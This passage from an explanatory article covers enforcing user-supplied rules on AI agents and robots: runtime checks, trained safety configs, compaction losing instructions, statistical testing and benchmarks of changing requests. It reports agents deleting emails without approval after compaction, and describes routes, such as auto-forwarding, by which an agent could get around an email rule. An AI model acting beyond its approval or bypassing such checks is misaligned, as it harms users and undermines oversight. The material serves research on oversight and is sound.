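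The checks are fast. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average and evaluating its conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took about 10 to 25 seconds per task. A rule that asks the user a question also adds the time the user takes to answer.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's model o1 write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of the eight scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one on deleting critical files that recognised only the files in its examples. Others were too broad. When the instruction was not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

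Newer systems try to translate written rules more reliably. *VIGIL* (2026) took an average of 4.38 seconds per recorded run, nearly all of it for one call to a language model that translates the rules. Its check during use took 0.27 seconds. *NOMOS* (2026) translates whole policy documents in advance and then decides on each tool call within microseconds. It relies only on information from the user and the tools, so under the email rule, the model can't unlock the send button by writing that the user has agreed.

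Checks can block an agent's actions without making it less successful. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), they can raise task success by blocking a mistaken database change that would have made the task impossible to complete. In customer-service tests in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), agents did as well with enforcement as without it on tasks where the system blocked an action.

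### Where the likeness to a shield ends

AgentSpec resembles a post-shield, but there is usually no model of what a website, a mailbox or another person will do next, so nobody can compute a winning region. A rule may therefore intervene too late. One of o1's driving rules stops the car when an obstacle comes within 5 metres, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. A shield built from a model of the brakes would brake early enough to avoid a collision.

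Some actions in a mailbox are like entering the service corridor that leads only to the kitchen. The agent could turn on automatic forwarding or write a program that sends mail by itself, and neither has to use the tool that the rule covers. A shield with a complete model of the mailbox would block these actions too. With AgentSpec, somebody has to think of each one and write a rule for it.

*ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, so it could in principle also cover programs that the agent writes. The paper tests it on 38 rules from software projects, including rules about the order of actions, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project. Pattern matching on single tool calls, the category that the paper puts AgentSpec in, handled only 45.3% of 190 test runs correctly, partly because it doesn't track earlier steps. AgentSpec's formal definition gives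 its checks access to the agent's history, so a developer could write a rule about order by hand, but the history doesn't predict what the next action will lead to.

### Training a model to follow supplied specifications

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow a safety config, a plain-language description of what it may and may not write. The config goes into the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before the conversation. In one example, a games company allows scenes with blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

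A training config allows or forbids each of eight categories of risk, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten templates turn these into 2,560 texts. The program pairs each training prompt with several configs, so the same answer can be right under one config and wrong under another. It scores candidate answers with a small penalty for an allowed risk, a medium one for failing to answer and a large one for a forbidden risk. The model learns from 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers, partly through DPO.

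The main test has 3,200 prompts and eight configs, three based on risks that training left out. Some prompts ask for allowed content, some for forbidden content and some for both. An answer's helpfulness adds to the model's score if the answer follows the config and subtracts from the score if it doesn't. A refusal scores zero, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024.

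| Model | Configs | Helpful and compliant | Helpful but forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config and five examples in the prompt | Seen in training | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Trained to follow configs | Seen in training | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Config and five examples in the prompt | New | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Trained to follow configs | New | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training made the model much more useful, even under new configs, but also more likely to write content the config forbids. In a smaller test with realistic configs and human judges, 77% of its answers were helpful and compliant, and 8% were helpful but included forbidden content. Newer models may do better, but an error rate near 8% is far too high for a hard rule.

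End users can't change these configs on their own. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the model's provider review every config and accept configs only from authorised customers, because otherwise anyone could permit harmful content. A new config can take effect without retraining, but only after this review.

### When the instruction disappears

An instruction works only while it remains in the text the model reads. When a conversation becomes too long, many agents replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had told her agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she said so, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she says lost the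 instruction. The agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested the same situation in 100 sessions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. These included 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary left out the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the share of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30% to 13%.

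Compaction seems especially likely to remove prohibitions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three user rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. AgentSpec stores its rules outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove them.

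### Adding and withdrawing the email rule

| Method | Adding the rule | How it can fail | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | New labels, a new cost model and more training | The model still sends some emails without asking | More training |
| Runtime rule | A few lines of code | The agent sends email by a route the rule doesn't cover | Delete the rule |
| Instruction in the prompt | One sentence | The model ignores the sentence or loses it | Another sentence |

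Fine-tuning suits rules that apply to everyone who uses a model. It makes little sense for a rule about one person's mailbox, because the developers would have to train and store a separate version of the model for that person, then train it again whenever the person changed their mind.

A runtime rule suits the request best if it covers every way of sending email. Each approval from the user should also apply to one specific message. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which concerns users whose instructions change over time, distinguishes giving information from giving permission. In its example, the agent asks why a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the customer must then separately confirm the exact cancellation. Similarly, a user who tells the agent which Sam they mean has not yet approved the message to Sam.

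If the user later says, "You don't need to ask any more," deleting the runtime rule lifts the block, but the model may keep asking because the original request is still in the conversation. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters sometimes kept following programming requirements that the user had withdrawn, more often when there were more requirements. This stopped when the model received a list of the requirements currently in force, at least in tests of up to eight turns.

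Withdrawing one rule also shouldn't switch off the others. *Agentao* (2026) keeps fixed safety checks and restrictions for the current task separate from the user's own rules, and a broad permission can't override a task restriction. The user could turn off the email confirmations, and the agent would still have to ask before deleting files.

A partial withdrawal is harder because a runtime rule needs precise terms. If the user says, "Ask me less often about routine replies," the rule needs a definition of "routine". The model can interpret the word, but it may not change its behaviour much. In *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), prompts that told two small open models to ask more or less often changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per task. A list of approved recipients is easier to enforce, and the user can add to it one name at a time.

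## Testing a change before and after it takes effect

Whether developers put a request into a policy, a shield or a prompt, they still have to check that the agent now behaves as the user wanted. For the delivery robot's kitchen ban, they could proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the robot can satisfy the request along with every other rule in force.
2. Run the old version on a fixed set of test deliveries and record what it does.
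3. Save the old version and decide what to do if the new one fails.
4. Run the new version on the same deliveries, and count violations of the old rules and the new one.
5. Measure the return and count the overrides.
6. Put the change into use and time how long the robot takes to comply.

### Before the change

If the owner bans the kitchen and the bedroom while the garden door is locked, no method can deliver the parcel. Similarly, Girstl and colleagues warn that if forbidden cells block the whole path in their maze, the highest possible rate of safely reached goals is zero. Corsi and colleagues' program checks at the start whether the robot is inside the winning region and reports failure if it isn't. But a robot that can only go back and forth between two permitted rooms passes this check, so developers also need to search the floor plan for a permitted route to the study. The search also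 gives the best permitted return, which is 12 under the kitchen ban.

The test deliveries must also give the robot a reason to break the new rule. If they all start in the garden, the old policy may never enter the kitchen, and the new policy could pass without having changed. Tomilin and colleagues found that even ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, ended within the limit at the easiest level of two CRAX tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. A safe score there is no evidence that a constrained algorithm works. *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark that changes programming tasks while an agent works on them, ensures that in each of its 120 scenarios the change matters to the task and at least one valid way to finish remains.

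Developers can test the old rules, except any the owner has withdrawn, by replaying saved deliveries that pass the stairs or the dog. For the new rule, they should add test runs that start at the kitchen door, in the service corridor or in the kitchen. They should report the results of these difficult runs separately, because violations will be more common in them than in daily use.

If an update goes wrong, the robot can fall back on the old policy with the kitchen shield, which earns 11 points per delivery. This is better than the usual remedy of restoring the previous version, because that version drives through the kitchen. If there is a toddler on the floor and the shield itself is at fault, the robot should stop. Developers should test the fallback before they need it, including by switching to it halfway through a delivery.

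### Reading the results together

Each measure can mislead when read alone. Suppose the test ends any delivery after 100 steps.

| Deliveries with a violation | Deliveries with an override | Average return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 11 | The shield works, but the policy still prefers the kitchen |
| None | None | 12 | The policy takes the best permitted route |
| None | None | 16 | The program doesn't recognise the kitchen |
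| None | None | −100 | The robot avoids the kitchen but never delivers |
| 25% | None | 13 | The policy meets a limit of 0.5 kitchen steps but breaks a ban |

The agent can only get a return of 16 by using the kitchen. If the return and route are unchanged and the program counts no violations, the cost has probably never triggered. Developers can check by driving a simulated robot through the kitchen once, which should add 2 to the violation count.

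Developers can't tell from zero violations with the shield on how the policy would behave alone, but they can find out by switching the shield off in a simulator. The override rate depends on whether it is measured per delivery or per action. If the shield overrides one action in 96% of deliveries, and deliveries average 9 steps, it replaces only about 11% of actions. More overrides don't necessarily mean worse performance, as the unicycle experiments showed.

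An average cost can hide rare violations, so developers should also report the share of deliveries that break the rule. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which tests a hard-constraint method on Safety-Gymnasium, reports a safety probability as well as the average cost.

### How many deliveries without a violation are enough

Suppose the robot breaks the rule in a share p of deliveries, and the deliveries are independent. The probability of seeing no violation in n deliveries is

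(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 deliveries without a violation, the limit is 0.99%, which supports a claim that the rate is under about 1%. To find the number of deliveries needed for a given claim, developers can solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The times below assume 8 seconds per delivery.

| Claimed violation rate | Deliveries needed, all without a violation | Time |
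|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 8 minutes |
| Under 1% | 299 | 40 minutes |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 6.7 hours |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 2.8 days |

For more than 30 cases, 3/n is a good approximation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

Developers should choose the number of deliveries in advance. If they allow for one violation, they need 473 deliveries to support a claim that the rate is under 1%. They can't run 299, see a violation and then keep going until the figures look better. If they change the policy after a failure, they need to start again with new deliveries.

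A policy can fail the test even if its violation rate is low enough. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.5% would complete 299 deliveries without a violation only 22% of the time. Developers who want a good policy to pass reliably need a longer test that allows a few violations.

The calculation also requires independent deliveries, so the 300 steps of one long delivery don't count as 300 tests. If neither the policy nor the simulator has any randomness, 300 runs from the same start all give the same result and count as one test. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test, so deliveries on a dry floor don't support a claim about a wet one. A shield with a mathematical proof still needs testing, because its floor plan or position sensor may be wrong.

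A training method may produce a better or worse policy the next time it runs, so testing one finished policy is different from testing the method. Tomilin and colleagues repeated training up to 20 times on each task at the easiest level. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended above and below the average score by about 90% of that score. This fell to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to have similar scores, which made the results look more certain than they were.

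### Time from request to compliance

Computing a new shield accounts for only part of the delay before the robot complies. Suppose the owner bans the kitchen at second 0, the new shield is ready at second 3, and the robot is in the kitchen at seconds 2 and 3. It reaches the study at second 4 and never goes back. The computation takes 3 seconds, but the robot takes 4 to comply and spends two steps in the kitchen after the request. Under Corsi and colleagues' handover, the old shield can stay in force even longer.

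Developers should measure the delay until the last violation ends, not until the first permitted action. A robot that is in the garden when the owner makes the request complies at once by accident, but may enter the kitchen on its next delivery. Developers should record the delay in both seconds and decisions, and keep watching for several deliveries. They should also measure success immediately after the change, as Khandelwal and colleagues suggest for edited specifications. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, criticises most evaluations for reporting only final scores, which don't show how the agent reached them.

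An average delay can mislead if it leaves out runs in which the agent never complied. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on shopping tasks in which a simulated user's wishes could change. The agent that never asked questions reacted fastest, in 4.23 turns on average, compared with 10.09 for the most successful agent. But these averages included only successful episodes, and after a change the faster agent succeeded 45.93% of the time, compared with 53.25% for the slower agent. A better measure is the share of all runs that comply within 1, 5 or 10 decisions.

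### Testing a change of preference

A policy that takes the user's preference weights as input can perform well on average while ignoring them. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard scores can miss this. Hypervolume, for instance, doesn't measure whether each result matches the weights the user chose. Expected utility, another common score, gives the agent credit for the best result it achieved under any weights, even if the user had chosen different ones.

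They propose to measure whether each objective improves as its weight rises, using rank correlation. Suppose developers test two robots at five kitchen penalties.

| Penalty per kitchen step | Robot A, average kitchen steps | Robot B, average kitchen steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both robots average 1.0 kitchen steps over the whole test. To calculate Spearman's rank correlation, developers rank the penalties from lowest to highest and the results from most kitchen steps to fewest. If d is the difference between the two ranks in each row, the correlation for n rows without ties is

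ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Robot A's ranks match exactly, so its correlation is 1. For Robot B, the squared rank differences add up to 20, which gives a correlation of 0. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the response, so a robot whose kitchen steps fell by only 0.01 at a time, from 1.02 to 0.98, would also score 1.

An agent that performs well under each preference separately may still fail when the preference changes mid-episode, so such a change needs its own test. Training usually draws new preference weights for each episode and keeps them fixed, so the agent may never have been trained on a switch. The old preference may also have led the agent to a state it would not have reached under the new one.

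Changing preferences partway through an episode also changes the score that counts as success. Suppose the robot has taken one step towards the kitchen when the owner sets penalties of 4.5 per kitchen step and 0.2 per bedroom step. The bedroom route would have been worth 11.4 from the start, but the robot now has to take one step back first, so the best it can achieve is 9.4. A test that required 11.4 would fail even if the robot responded perfectly. Developers should switch preferences at different points in the episode, compare each result with the best still possible, and repeat the same episodes without a switch.

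They should also test several changes in quick succession. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that adjusts a walking robot's preference weights as conditions change. To avoid unstable switching, the program holds the weights fixed between updates, and its training penalises the squared distance between successive weights. Moving from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) in one step gives a squared distance of 0.72, while three equal steps give 0.08 each, or 0.24 in total. Gradual changes therefore incur a smaller total penalty in training, but a user would wait longer for the full effect.

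De las Heras Molins and colleagues did switch preferences halfway through a 1,000-step episode, but they judged the result only qualitatively.

### What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks vary

Benchmarks such as Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX give an agent a task, a cost and usually a cost limit. The standard comparisons train and test the agent under the same constraint. They therefore measure how well an algorithm learns to satisfy a constraint, but not how well a trained agent satisfies one added later.

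Another CRAX experiment is closer to the kitchen request. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents with ordinary PPO on the hardest level of several tasks, then used the agents' parameters to start constrained training for the second half of the steps. On a simulated arm, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit at the end. On a walking task with hazards, constrained training from the beginning had made the agent too cautious, and starting from the unconstrained policy worked better. In navigation, starting from the unconstrained policy brought no improvement.

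Girstl and colleagues moved the costs after initial training. They then updated the system in stages and froze all its networks during each evaluation, so that learning couldn't affect the score. In both studies, the requirement changed between phases of training, not during an episode.

### Benchmarks that change the request during a task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests changes during an episode more directly, using language-model agents. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a place on a map. A simulated user adds, corrects or withdraws a requirement after the agent has taken 60% as many actions as it took without an interruption. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completes within a given number of actions after the update. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task without telling the agent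 about the update.

When the user added a requirement, the best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of tasks within 10 further actions and 55% within 30. The other models completed between 23% and 44% within 30. Opus completed 91 of the 165 tasks with the update but only 22 without it, so most of its success depended on the new information. When the user withdrew a requirement, agents often succeeded without the update, so a high score there is weaker evidence that they responded to it. The test is also easier than handling a real change of mind, because the updates complete or correct the original request without invalidating finished work.

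*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 315 customer-service tasks in which a simulated user moves on to a new goal, for instance from checking transactions to disputing one. It counts the turns an agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, first use a relevant tool, and achieve the goal. An agent counts as recovering from a change if it only acknowledges the change and doesn't hand the user over to a person. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Claude still had a higher task score than GPT-4o, 69.90% compared with 59.53%.

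Users don't always announce a change. In Drift-Bench++, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a question from the agent can prompt the user to reconsider, and the user may not fully state the new preference. The user also has limited patience, so the agent can't keep asking. In retail tasks, an agent that never asked questions succeeded after 33.25% of changes, while the best method succeeded after 61.93%.

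Zhang and colleagues also measured how often an agent failed because it was still following the old wish. In the shopping tasks, one method had the lowest rate of such failures, 4.43%, but also the lowest success rate after the wish changed, 40.82%.

All three benchmarks use simulated users and a fixed definition of success. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study with human participants, people disagreed about what was good enough. They also changed their minds partway through a task, and the agent struggled to backtrack when they did.
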